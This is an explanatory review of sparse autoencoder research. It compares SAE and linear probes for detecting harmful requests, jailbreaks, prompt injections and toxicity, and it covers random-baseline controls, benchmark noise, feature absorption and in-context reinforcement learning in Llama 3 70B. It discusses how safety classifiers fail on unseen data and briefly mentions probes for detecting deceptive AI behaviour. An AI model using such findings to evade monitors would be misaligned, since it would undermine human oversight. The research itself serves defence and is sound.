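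The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a publicly available safety test, with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks to some harmful requests. It also wrapped some requests in harmless tasks that only ask the model to process the text, so that a prompt could look harmful without being harmful. The out-of-distribution set used different sources, jailbreaks and harmless tasks, and it included harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. Where jailbreaks varied in strength, the team put the weaker ones in the training data. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set had 1,014 and the out-of-distribution set had 3,850.

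The probes read layer 20. Taking the maximum over all tokens generally worked best, but using only the token that marks the end of the user's message worked about as well. Smith and colleagues suspect that the model gathers information about harmful content at that token. This could explain why pooling helped them less than it had helped Bricken and colleagues.

The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. Single features did much worse and could not fit the training data. With five or more features, a k-sparse probe closed most of the gap, and with about 20 it fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on new examples of the same kind. But it did worse than the linear probe on the out-of-distribution set, where the team had predicted it would do better. Choosing the features by L1 regression instead of by mean difference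 gave similar results.

The SAEs may have trailed the linear probe partly because they did not suit chat. They came from Gemma Scope and were trained on the chat model's activations, but the text was general text formatted as user messages, with none of the model's own replies. Finetuning the SAEs on real chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs on chat data alone brought no clear further gain, and neither did adding the probe's own prompts to the finetuning data.

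The SAE probes did worse than the linear probe on a task whose answer was linearly readable from the activations. But the linear probe scored 0.999, so an SAE probe could at best tie with it. Because of this ceiling effect, the study can't show how the two would compare on a task where linear probes do poorly.

Smith and colleagues called the probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to make them change course. They gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority because of these results and other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes again outperformed SAE probes, this time at detecting deceptive behaviour.

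### Possible reasons for the poor transfer

Smith and colleagues tested whether the SAE itself was losing information by training linear probes on its reconstructions, x̂, instead of on the original activations, x. These probes use every active feature, so the limit on k cannot explain their results. The table shows how much AUC these probes lost compared with a probe on the original activations.

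| SAE | Training set | Test set, same distribution | Out-of-distribution set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Finetuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss was negligible on familiar requests. Out of distribution it was 0.048, which means that the probe put about 5% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 0.1% for the original probe. The reconstruction evidently kept enough information to sort familiar requests, but some of the information that had helped the linear probe transfer was missing or harder to read.

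Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn from its training data. Noise is specific to the training examples. Spurious correlations also hold for new examples from the same source, but fail elsewhere. The true signal holds everywhere. Noise was not the problem here, because both kinds of probe did almost perfectly on new examples from the same source. The SAE probes must therefore have relied more on spurious correlations, and Smith and colleagues offer four possible reasons:

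- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not give a good sparse probe.
- The concept may be simple, but the SAE may have learned its components imprecisely.
- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the SAE, so that the probe has to approximate them with other features.
- The SAE may represent the spurious patterns just as well as the true signal, which leaves a sparse probe no reason to prefer the true signal.

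The researchers guess that the cause is a mixture of imprecise features, missing features, and a concept too complicated for a sparse probe. Better training could fix the first two problems but not the third.

Further experiments could distinguish between these explanations. The reconstruction result already suggests that the SAE loses or distorts something useful. If transfer recovered after adding back the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, that would suggest the SAE is missing directions. If the k-sparse probe improved only once it had hundreds of features, harmful intent would probably be spread over many concepts. Removing suspicious features before fitting the probe would test for spurious ones, though Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on other tasks and saw only small gains.

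The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected to treating these results as a test of SAEs. Like the commenter on the 113-dataset comparison, he thought that even a perfect SAE might not make sparse probes better than ordinary ones. He saw the experiment as testing whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is a claim about classification. One of the study's authors replied that a slightly worse SAE probe would have been acceptable, but that a substantial gap suggests the SAE did not find the right concepts. Marks thought it would be fairer to let a person choose which features the probe may use, based on their understanding of them.

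Another commenter pointed out that a feature may capture the model's own notion of harm, which may not match the datasets' labels. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, for example whether it will refuse after reading part of a request. If features predicted behaviour well but labels badly, the difference between the two notions of harm would explain the poor results on the labels.

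### A toxicity classifier with no learned weights

Toxic language might suit a small set of features better than harmful intent does, since a single insult can be enough to make a text toxic. *Qwen-Scope* describes a classifier for it that learns no weights. For each feature f at a given layer, the team computed

Δ_f = P(f fires | toxic text) − P(f fires | clean text)

A feature fires on a text if it is non-zero on any token. The classifier keeps the K features with the largest Δ_f and labels a text toxic if any of them fires. The team tested values of K from 1 to 10 on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, in 13 languages. For each language, they used about 4,000 labelled texts to choose the features and 1,000 others to test them. Half the texts in each set were toxic.

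In English, the best layer gave an F1 score above 0.90 for both models. Calling every text toxic would score 0.67 on such a test set. Adding features beyond the first few helped little, likely in part because each extra feature can also raise false alarms. If ten features each fired independently on 3% of clean texts, together they would flag 26% of them. The method needs few labels, since choosing features with a tenth of the data preserved about 99% of the performance.

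Features chosen on English texts also worked well in several European languages, including Russian and French. They did worse in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. This drop is a milder version of the "living room" problem.

*Qwen-Scope* compares the classifier only with variants of itself that use different layers, values of K and amounts of data. It reports no results for a linear probe on the same activations or a simple list of toxic words, so the F1 score shows that the features can detect toxic English, but not that they do so better than a method that needs less compute. The headline score is also slightly inflated because it comes from the layer that did best on the test texts, although choosing the layer using the feature-selection data usually gave a score close to it.

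### Malicious prompts from unseen datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows that a malicious-prompt classifier's high score can be misleading when the test texts come from the same source as the training texts. Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secret information, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material such as emails that a model processes for its user. Fomin merged two similar datasets, leaving 17, then trained a classifier on all but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

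The classifiers are tested on datasets left out of their training because many of the datasets contain only one class. If every prompt in a dataset of emails is harmless, a classifier can learn that anything formatted as an email is harmless. In an ordinary test, where the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts, this shortcut raises the classifier's score. A linear probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation but only 0.912 on datasets left out of its training.

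A classifier on SAE features did worse still on the unseen datasets, with an AUC of 0.838. It could use all 131,072 features, unlike a k-sparse probe. The features came from layer 27, but the difference in layers doesn't explain the gap, because a linear probe on the raw activations was slightly more accurate at that layer than at the last one. The comparison was different on other models. The table gives the percentage of prompts classified correctly in the datasets left out of training.

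| Model | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.8 | 74.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (partial test) | 83.0 | 81.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.3 | 76.2 |

The Gemma result is the exception to the general pattern, but it may be due more to the cut-off between malicious and harmless prompts than to the features. The raw probe on Gemma had an AUC of 0.920, slightly higher than on Llama, even though its accuracy was much lower. A probe can rank prompts well and still misclassify many of them if its cut-off is in the wrong place for a new dataset. The accuracies alone don't show whether the SAE probe on Gemma also ranked prompts better than the raw probe did.

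The Llama-3.1-8B results also vary a lot between datasets. SAE features were more accurate on 9 of the 17 datasets, often by a small margin, and raw activations on 8. The raw probe was better overall, mainly because the SAE classifier did very badly on a few datasets. More than two thirds of the overall difference comes from a single large dataset of prompt injections, on which the SAE classifier got 26.1% right and the raw probe 63.1%.

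Fomin then checked which SAE features depended on particular datasets. For each feature, he compared its weight w in the full classifier with its weight w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ when dataset i was left out:

r = minᵢ (w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w)

If a feature's weight falls from 0.8 in the full classifier to 0.2 when one dataset is missing, the ratio r is 0.25. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if r was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). The share ranges from 14% to 56% for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama fired clearly more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so checking firing rates alone would not have exposed them.

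Some of these features may be legitimate. Six of them depended on a dataset of attempts to extract a password, the benchmark's only source of such attacks. A feature that correctly recognised these attacks could lose its weight when that dataset was left out, and the measure would then count it as a shortcut. The percentages also do not show that SAE features are more prone to shortcuts than raw activations, because Fomin did not apply the measure to raw activations, whose individual coordinates are hard to interpret. A separate test does suggest that SAE features make it easy to tell which dataset a prompt came from. At layer 27, a classifier on SAE features identified the dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with 86.4% for one on raw activations.

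Removing the shortcuts hardly helped. On Llama, zeroing the 14 features lowered the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried similar information. On Gemma, zeroing the 22 features raised accuracy by 0.7 points. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the drop on unseen datasets.

Performance in a deployed product would be a more realistic test, but there is little public evidence of it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has described using SAE probes to detect personal data for the Japanese technology company Rakuten. According to Fomin, Goodfire compared activation probes with language models acting as judges, but it used proprietary data, so others cannot easily check the comparison.

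### Finding flaws in datasets

In the DeepMind study, Smith and colleagues used SAE features to inspect their data before running the experiments, which may have changed their results. In an early version, one of the features that best separated the harmless Alpaca prompts from the harmful HarmBench ones seemed to respond to question marks. The team found that only Alpaca contained questions and the harmful prompts were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well just by checking for a question mark. They also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and made the formats uniform beforehand.

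Without this cleaning, the linear probe would presumably have learned the same cues and transferred less well, so its score of 0.999 is partly due to the SAE. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this, and doubt that they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data.

Kantamneni and colleagues, however, inspected a linear probe another way, by running it over general text and reading the passages on which it scored highest. If a supposed harmfulness probe had learned to detect questions instead, those passages should contain unusually many questions. With this method and other simple baselines, they could identify the same spurious correlations and poor labels in their datasets that they had found with SAE features.

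One of their cases involved CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. According to Smith and colleagues' summary, so many of the labels were wrong that a single SAE feature predicted grammaticality about as accurately as the labels did. A feature can expose such errors because the SAE is trained without the labels. If one label in five is wrong, even a perfect detector will agree with the labels only 80% of the time, and the sentences where they disagree should be rechecked. An ordinary probe is trained on the faulty labels, but it can still expose errors if they are scattered enough that it learns the general pattern instead of the mistakes.

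SAE features may still make the search easier. A linear probe adds all its evidence into a single score, so a weak shortcut could be hard to spot behind a stronger signal. An SAE lists the candidate shortcuts separately, each with a label. Training an SAE takes extra compute, but the SAE does not have to come from the model that the developer wants to monitor. Since the flaw is in the data, Smith and colleagues suggest that developers could use public SAEs for a model like Gemma 2 to check a dataset meant for a larger model. To measure the benefit, researchers could plant known shortcuts in a clean dataset and count how many each method finds.

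### Discovering concepts and detecting them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. In a detection task, the researcher specifies the concept in advance, such as harmful intent, and needs a classifier for it. In a discovery task, the researcher has a question and needs to find the concept that answers it. That concept may be familiar. For example, the DeepMind team did not know that question marks separated its two datasets.

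Peng and colleagues' main example is a method for finding out what makes people click on a headline. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, selects the features that predict clicks, and has a language model describe those features. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for instance that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. They report that the method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than alternatives such as topic models or prompting a language model, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

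They give two reasons why SAEs should do better at discovering unknown concepts than at detecting known ones. First, an SAE supplies a list of specific concepts that is short enough to search, which a classifier for one concept does not. Second, errors in the features matter less in discovery, because once a feature has suggested a concept, the researcher can mark every text that contains it and test the hypothesis without the SAE. This check can reveal that the feature misses half the relevant headlines or has a misleading label, whereas in a deployed detector the same fault would lead to missed cases.

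Peng and colleagues explain the poor detection results by noting that the reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. The DeepMind measurements fit this explanation, but it is incomplete, because a probe trained on limited data can still benefit if the SAE makes the remaining information easier to learn from. The Gemma-3-27B result leaves this possible. Peng and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs will become useful for known concepts.

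The question-mark feature is a good example of the kind of discovery they have in mind. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to find label errors and spurious correlations, but ordinary probes could find these too, so SAEs were useful but not necessary. The headline study is better evidence that SAEs have an advantage, because it compared them with other methods of discovery. Finding a flaw doesn't guarantee a remedy. The DeepMind team could clean its data once it knew about the question marks, but Fomin removed dozens of suspected shortcuts from two classifiers with almost no improvement.

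Much of the work on reinforcement learning is detection rather than discovery. A researcher looking for a feature that tracks a Q-value already knows the target and can train a linear probe for it. Finding out what reinforcement learning has changed in a model is closer to discovery, because researchers don't know the changes in advance.

The division leaves out a case that Marks considers more important than discovery, in which a developer knows which concept is causing trouble but has no data that isolates it. In earlier work, Marks and his co-authors studied a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They corrected it without any examples labelled for gender by removing features that a person judged to be about gender. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, which makes the task easier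 than it had seemed, but he still thinks few other methods could solve harder problems of this kind. One person who replied to him doubted that such problems would be common in practice, since a developer with the resources for a lot of interpretability work could use them to create the missing data.

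## Controls with random autoencoders, repeated runs and known answers

Searching an SAE for the feature that best tracks a Q-value always turns up a best match, even if none of the features is related to the Q-value. Researchers can better judge the match if they know how well unrelated features, partly random autoencoders and untrained networks score, and whether a second SAE gives the same result.

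### The best of many accidental correlations

Over n examples, the correlation between one unrelated feature and the target varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The largest of M independent draws from a standard normal distribution is roughly √(2 ln M), so the best accidental correlation among M features is about √(2 ln M / n). This formula gives slightly too high a value when n is small. For 65,536 features and 100 examples, it gives 0.47, while a more exact calculation gives about 0.41. The number of features has little effect because the formula uses only its logarithm. If overlaps between the features left only a tenth as many independent ones, the formula would still give 0.42 for 100 examples.

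Dependence between the examples matters much more. Consecutive steps of a game, or consecutive tokens of a text, resemble each other, so each new one adds little information. Suppose the feature has a correlation of ρ₁ with its own value one step earlier, the target has a correlation of ρ₂ with its previous value, and both correlations fade geometrically over longer gaps. Then n examples are worth only about

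n_eff ≈ n (1 − ρ₁ρ₂) / (1 + ρ₁ρ₂)

independent ones. If both correlations are 0.9, 1,000 steps count as about 105, and the best accidental correlation rises from 0.15 to 0.46. Rare events are another hazard. If an episode contains a single reward, any feature that happens to fire on that step and nowhere else correlates perfectly with the reward.

Testing only the chosen feature on held-out data removes the advantage of searching through many features. With 1,000 independent held-out examples, an unrelated feature would have a correlation above 0.06 or below -0.06 only about 5% of the time. Each episode or text has to be entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, because otherwise the test set contains near-copies of the training examples.

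A permutation test measures how strong a correlation the search finds by chance. The researcher pairs each episode's activations with the targets from a different episode, repeats the entire search, and records the best correlation. If the real search finds a stronger correlation than all of 999 shuffled searches, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. Shuffling whole episodes preserves the dependence between neighbouring steps, but it requires a fair number of episodes, since three can be ordered in only six ways.

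Neither method rules out a common cause. If rewards usually grow towards the end of an episode, a feature that follows position in the text will correlate with them in new episodes too. The same problem can affect the search for features that track temporal difference errors in a language model, because those errors change systematically as learning proceeds. One way to detect such correlations is to repeat the search on a system that should not contain the feature.

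### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well an SAE scores when part of it cannot learn. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- *Frozen decoder.* The feature directions stay at random values, while the encoder learns when to switch each feature on.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
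- *Frozen encoder.* Each feature responds to a random direction in the activations. Only its threshold and the decoder learn.

The SAEs had 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 on Llama-3-8B, and were trained on 500 million tokens. To test single features as detectors, the team used the k-sparse procedure with k = 1. The tasks included recognising professions, sentiment, programming languages and news topics. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active features per token. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that applies the limit on active features to a whole batch of tokens at once.

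| SAE | Variance explained, Gemma layer 12 | One-feature accuracy, Gemma layer 12 | One-feature accuracy, Gemma layer 19 | One-feature accuracy, Llama layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.806 | 0.766 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.689 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.758 | 0.752 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.722 | 0.713 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. They argue that a large dictionary can inflate probing scores by itself, because some of its tens of thousands of features will align with a concept by chance.

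"Match" overstates how close the baselines came to the trained SAE in some of these results. With five features instead of one, the trained SAE at layer 19 scored 0.900 and the best baseline 0.829, which are error rates of 10% and 17%. In the team's own significance tests, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 one-feature comparisons, even with only three seeds.

The baselines are also less random than they sound. A probe reads feature values, which the encoder computes, and an SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder. A soft-frozen decoder can also change a lot in training. A decoder direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

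For probing, the frozen encoder is therefore the most informative control. It achieved about 60% to 80% of the trained SAE's margin over guessing, depending on the model and layer. A one-feature accuracy of 0.72 is less impressive compared with the frozen encoder's 0.64 than with 0.50 for guessing, but the trained SAE did learn something that random directions lack. The same control would suit a search for reinforcement learning features. If the best feature in a frozen-encoder SAE tracks the target nearly as well as the trained SAE's best feature, the match is little evidence of what the trained SAE has learned.

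Accurate feature descriptions also don't reliably distinguish a fully trained SAE from a control. Given a feature's description, a language model predicted which texts activate the feature with 90% accuracy for the trained BatchTopK SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. Even with a frozen encoder, roughly 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

### Autoencoders on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the transformer rather than the SAE. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on the trained model, on the model before training, and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a further control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place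 of each token's embedding, so that even two occurrences of the same token had different embeddings.

A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, then used the labels to judge which highlighted tokens had activated each feature. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The randomised models did relatively worse at small sizes such as 70 million parameters.

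A random transformer can produce features with good labels because it preserves much of its input. The same word still leads to similar activations, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word, and such a feature is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over tokens, using the entropy −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is token i's share of the total activation. The entropy is 0 for a feature that fires on one token and about 2.1 for one spread evenly over eight. In the trained model the entropy rose from layer to layer, while the random models' features tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens.

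The paper claims only that average label scores can fail to reveal the difference between trained and random models, not that SAEs find nothing more in trained ones. A feature labelled "rewards" might have a high label score but only detect the word "reward", which it could do just as well in an untrained network. Running the same search on a network with randomised weights would show how much of a correlation comes from the text itself.

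### Noise between reruns

Small differences between SAEs may also be noise in the test. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the tests in SAEBench five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. The SAE had about 65,000 features and came from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. If the scores have a standard deviation s over the five runs, two single runs must differ by at least

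2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. The factor 2.776 allows for having estimated s from only five runs.

| Probing test | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Standard, 5 features | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| 113 datasets, 1 feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 113 datasets, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

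The standard test uses 5 datasets, and the other test is based on the collection by Kantamneni and colleagues. At layer 12, the frozen decoder scored 0.029 lower than the trained SAE on one-feature accuracy. That gap is too small to trust from single runs of the standard test. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds, which reduces the noise, but the gap was still not significant.

Retraining the SAE adds more variation. Chanin trained four similar variants of one design with three seeds each. On the standard one-feature test, a different variant scored best with each seed. The 113-dataset test detected a small real difference between the variants when it used one or five features, but not when it used 16. If a paper reports a slightly better SAE from one training run and five datasets, the improvement may therefore be due to the random seed.

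### Random seeds and massive activations

Retraining also changes the features. Delisle and Tan report that in earlier work by Paulo and Belrose, two SAEs trained on the same activations of Llama-3-8B with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. Delisle and Tan's own SAEs, which covered ten models, shared between 44% and 68%. They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some feature in the other SAE.

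Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. In models with massive activations, the top features were less stable than features picked at random, the opposite of what one would expect. In five such models, on average, between 43 and 48 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in a second SAE, compared with between 19 and 27 of 50 random features.

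The cause is the single direction that holds nearly all the variance in these models. A TopK SAE can rebuild it with one feature, or with several whose sideways parts cancel. For example, the vector (1, 0) equals 0.625 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.625 × (0.8, −0.6). There are infinitely many such combinations, and the random seed determines which one the SAE learns. Setting one of these features to zero leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which disturbs the model and makes the zeroed feature look important. An L1 penalty favours the single feature because its weight is 1, while the weights of the two features in the example add up to 1.25. SAEs trained with a ReLU and an L1 penalty shared at least 95% of their top 50 features in every model tested.

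Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction from the activations before passing them to the SAE, a remedy they call a bypass. Let x be an activation with the average activation subtracted, and let v be the dominant direction, scaled to length 1.

1. Compute the part of x along v, which is (v·x)v.
2. Subtract it, and train the SAE to rebuild what is left.
3. When using the SAE inside the model, add (v·x)v and the average back to the SAE's output.

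In the affected models, the bypass raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another SAE from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, but it hardly affected probing. Delisle and Tan chose the 20 most informative features for each of four text classification tasks, covering sentiment, news topics and emotions, and averaged each feature over up to 64 tokens. Mean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model, and accuracy on single tasks changed by between −2.4 and +3.1 points. Massive activations therefore seem unlikely to explain why SAE probes do worse than linear probes, at least on tasks like these. They matter more for studies that select features by their effect on the model.

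Someone who trains a crosscoder to see what reinforcement learning changed in a model could mistake an effect of the random seed for an effect of the training. In crosscoders trained on pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, the bypass raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred across seeds from 3–4% to 83–93%.

The natural way to check whether a feature tracks a reward is to train several SAEs and repeat the search in each. The features will be numbered differently, but each SAE should contain one that tracks the reward about equally well on held-out data.

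### Tests with known features

Synthetic data allow a more direct test because the researcher knows which features the SAE should find. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated activations by adding up about 20 at a time. They then trained four SAE designs with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all 3,200 features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained roughly two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none. The BatchTopK SAE, for instance, found 3 of the 3,200, counting a feature as found if its cosine similarity with a learned feature was above 0.8.

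In a second version, some features were thousands of times as common as others, as in real text. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them the most common ones. TopK's advantage may be specific to this artificial setting, since on real activations its frozen baselines came about as close to its trained SAE as the other designs' baselines came to theirs.

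The bias towards common features makes an SAE's training data important. A concept that rarely appears in the data may not get its own feature, even if the model represents it well. This could be one reason finetuning SAEs on chat data helped Smith and colleagues detect harmful requests. It is also a concern for anyone who uses an SAE trained on general web text to study a model's behaviour in a reinforcement learning environment.

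Chanin tested the probing score on a more realistic synthetic model, with 16,384 known features that include hierarchies and correlations. Across 35 SAEs, the accuracy of one-feature probes had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how well the SAE had recovered the true directions. For features too rare to fit in the SAEs, the correlation was 0.01, as expected. One-feature probing can therefore rank SAEs reasonably well, even though an SAE with random parts also gets a fairly good score. Probing with 16 features was too easy a test. Nearly all the trained SAEs exceeded 0.99 accuracy on single features they had room to learn, although their recovery scores (average cosines with the true directions) ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

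### Splitting and absorption

Absorption, the fault that stops the "starts with S" feature from activating on "short", can be hard to notice in a correlation. In the toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the general concept was present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%. The feature for the general concept never gives a false alarm, but it misses the inputs that contain the specific concept, which are one case in five. Its correlation with the general concept would still be 0.87, so a search based on correlation could easily return it as an accurate match.

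Absorption can reduce the L1 penalty on an input from 2 to about 1.41. Suppose the general and specific concepts have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. With a separate feature for each concept, an input that contains both needs two active features with values of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature of length 1 that points along the sum of the two directions can reconstruct the same input with a value of √2 ≈ 1.41. Since the specific concept never appears without the general one, absorbing the general concept into the specific concept's feature does not increase the loss on other inputs.

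In Gemma-2-2B, the feature for "short" has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main S feature's. But on the token "short" it activates about five times as strongly as the main feature usually does, so it contributes about as much of the S direction. When Chanin and colleagues set it to zero, the model's ability to name the first letter fell far more than when they removed any other feature. The effect disappeared once they removed the S component from the feature's direction.

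Feature splitting is a milder problem than absorption. In one SAE, "starts with L" had split into two features, one for capital L and one for lowercase l, and a probe that uses both recovers the concept. To detect splits, Chanin and colleagues added features to a k-sparse probe one at a time and counted a split whenever the F1 score rose by more than 0.03. Absorption is harder to repair by adding features, because the missing cases can be scattered over many features, each specific to one word.

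Their absorption rate is a share of the tokens starting with a given letter that the linear probe classifies correctly. It counts those on which none of the split features fire and one other feature, aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The measure is conservative because it ignores cases where several features share the absorbed direction or where the main feature fires weakly. The rate rose with the width and sparsity of the SAE. In SAEs with more active features per token, the detectors caught more of the right tokens but also fired on more of the wrong ones.

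Matryoshka SAEs, a later design, are meant to prevent absorption by nesting dictionaries of increasing size inside one another. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself, so a general feature in the smallest one cannot have exceptions that are covered only by specific features in a larger one. In the synthetic test with unequal frequencies, Korznikov and colleagues found that this design recovered slightly more of the moderately common features but fewer of the most common ones. It was still among the three designs that recovered only 7–9% overall.

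### Board games

Board games offer known answers in a network that has learned from data. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied two small transformers, one trained on transcripts of 16 million human chess games and the other on transcripts of 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Both learned to predict the next move, without reinforcement learning. Transcripts don't record which piece is on which square, but researchers can compute this from the moves, and earlier work had shown that linear probes can read it from the models' activations.

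The team trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them against a list of yes/no facts about the board. For chess, the list included each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, or 768 facts, and a separate list covered strategic facts such as pins. The first score, coverage, looks for the best single feature for each fact:

coverage = average over facts g of max over i, t of F1(fᵢ > t · fᵢ^max, g)

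Here fᵢ is the value of feature i, fᵢ^max is the highest value it takes in the data, and t is a cut-off between 0 and 0.9. A score of 1 means that every fact has a feature that detects it perfectly.

Coverage penalises features that detect a fact in only some of the positions where it is true. If a feature fires on one common arrangement of pieces, it may always correctly indicate a certain knight but miss 90% of the positions that contain it, for an F1 of 0.18. The second score, board reconstruction, gives credit for such features. On 1,000 games, the team found the features for which a fact was true at least 95% of the time they fired. On another 1,000 games, the team predicted that a fact was true whenever any of the features for that fact fired, and compared the resulting board with the real one. A concept can still score well this way when absorption has split it across many specific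 features.

Many features only reflected surface properties such as particular tokens. Others detected facts about the board, including a knight on f3 and a rook threatening a queen anywhere, with precision above 0.95. The random-network control also gave a clearer result than it had for language. According to Heap and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues' SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from the trained chess model than from one with random weights. A plausible reason is that the state of the board depends on the whole sequence of moves, so a feature tied to the current token cannot capture it.

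The "known answers" still depend on which facts the researchers choose, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. The knight feature, for example, detects a knight that belongs to the player about to move. Across positions from both players' turns, it would match neither "white knight on f3" nor "black knight on f3" well, although it tracks a real property of the game.

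## A language model that learns from rewards in its prompt

A language model does in-context reinforcement learning when it gets better at a game from the moves and points recorded in its prompt. In the main study, researchers found SAE features in Meta's Llama 3 70B that track Q-values and temporal difference (TD) errors. The model did worse when they switched off features that track TD errors. It is harder to establish that the model runs a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses these quantities.

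### The Q-learning update

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward r and arrives in state s′, it computes the TD error δ and corrects the estimate:

δ = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α δ

Here γ is the discount factor, and the learning rate α sets how far each error moves the estimate. The maximum means the agent values the next state by the best action available there.

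Suppose α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The current estimate for the first step is 2, the step gives no reward, and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 4. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6, so the estimate rises to 2.8. The agent then takes that best action, and the episode ends with a reward of 1. No state follows, so the error is 1 − 4 = −3, and the estimate of 4 falls to 2.5. This drop doesn't affect the estimate for the first step until the next episode. If 2.5 is still the best value in the second state then, the error on the first step will be 0.9 × 2.5 − 2.8 = −0.55.

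### Choices in the Two-Step Task

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B play a game with this structure, called the Two-Step Task. The model chooses Left or Right and sees an apple or an orange, which earns no points. It then chooses Left or Right again and receives a fixed number of points for that pair of choices. Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes, with random moves in the first seven episodes of each run. The 70B model scored clearly above chance and often found the best sequence, while the 8B version stayed roughly at chance.

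The team then fitted several models of behaviour to Llama's choices and scored each by its negative log-likelihood, the sum of −ln p over all choices, where p is the probability that the fitted model gave to the choice Llama made. A lower score means a better fit. Q-learning scored 2,729. A "myopic" version with γ = 0, which ignores future rewards, scored 2,864, and a model that repeats frequent past choices scored 5,745, worse than chance.

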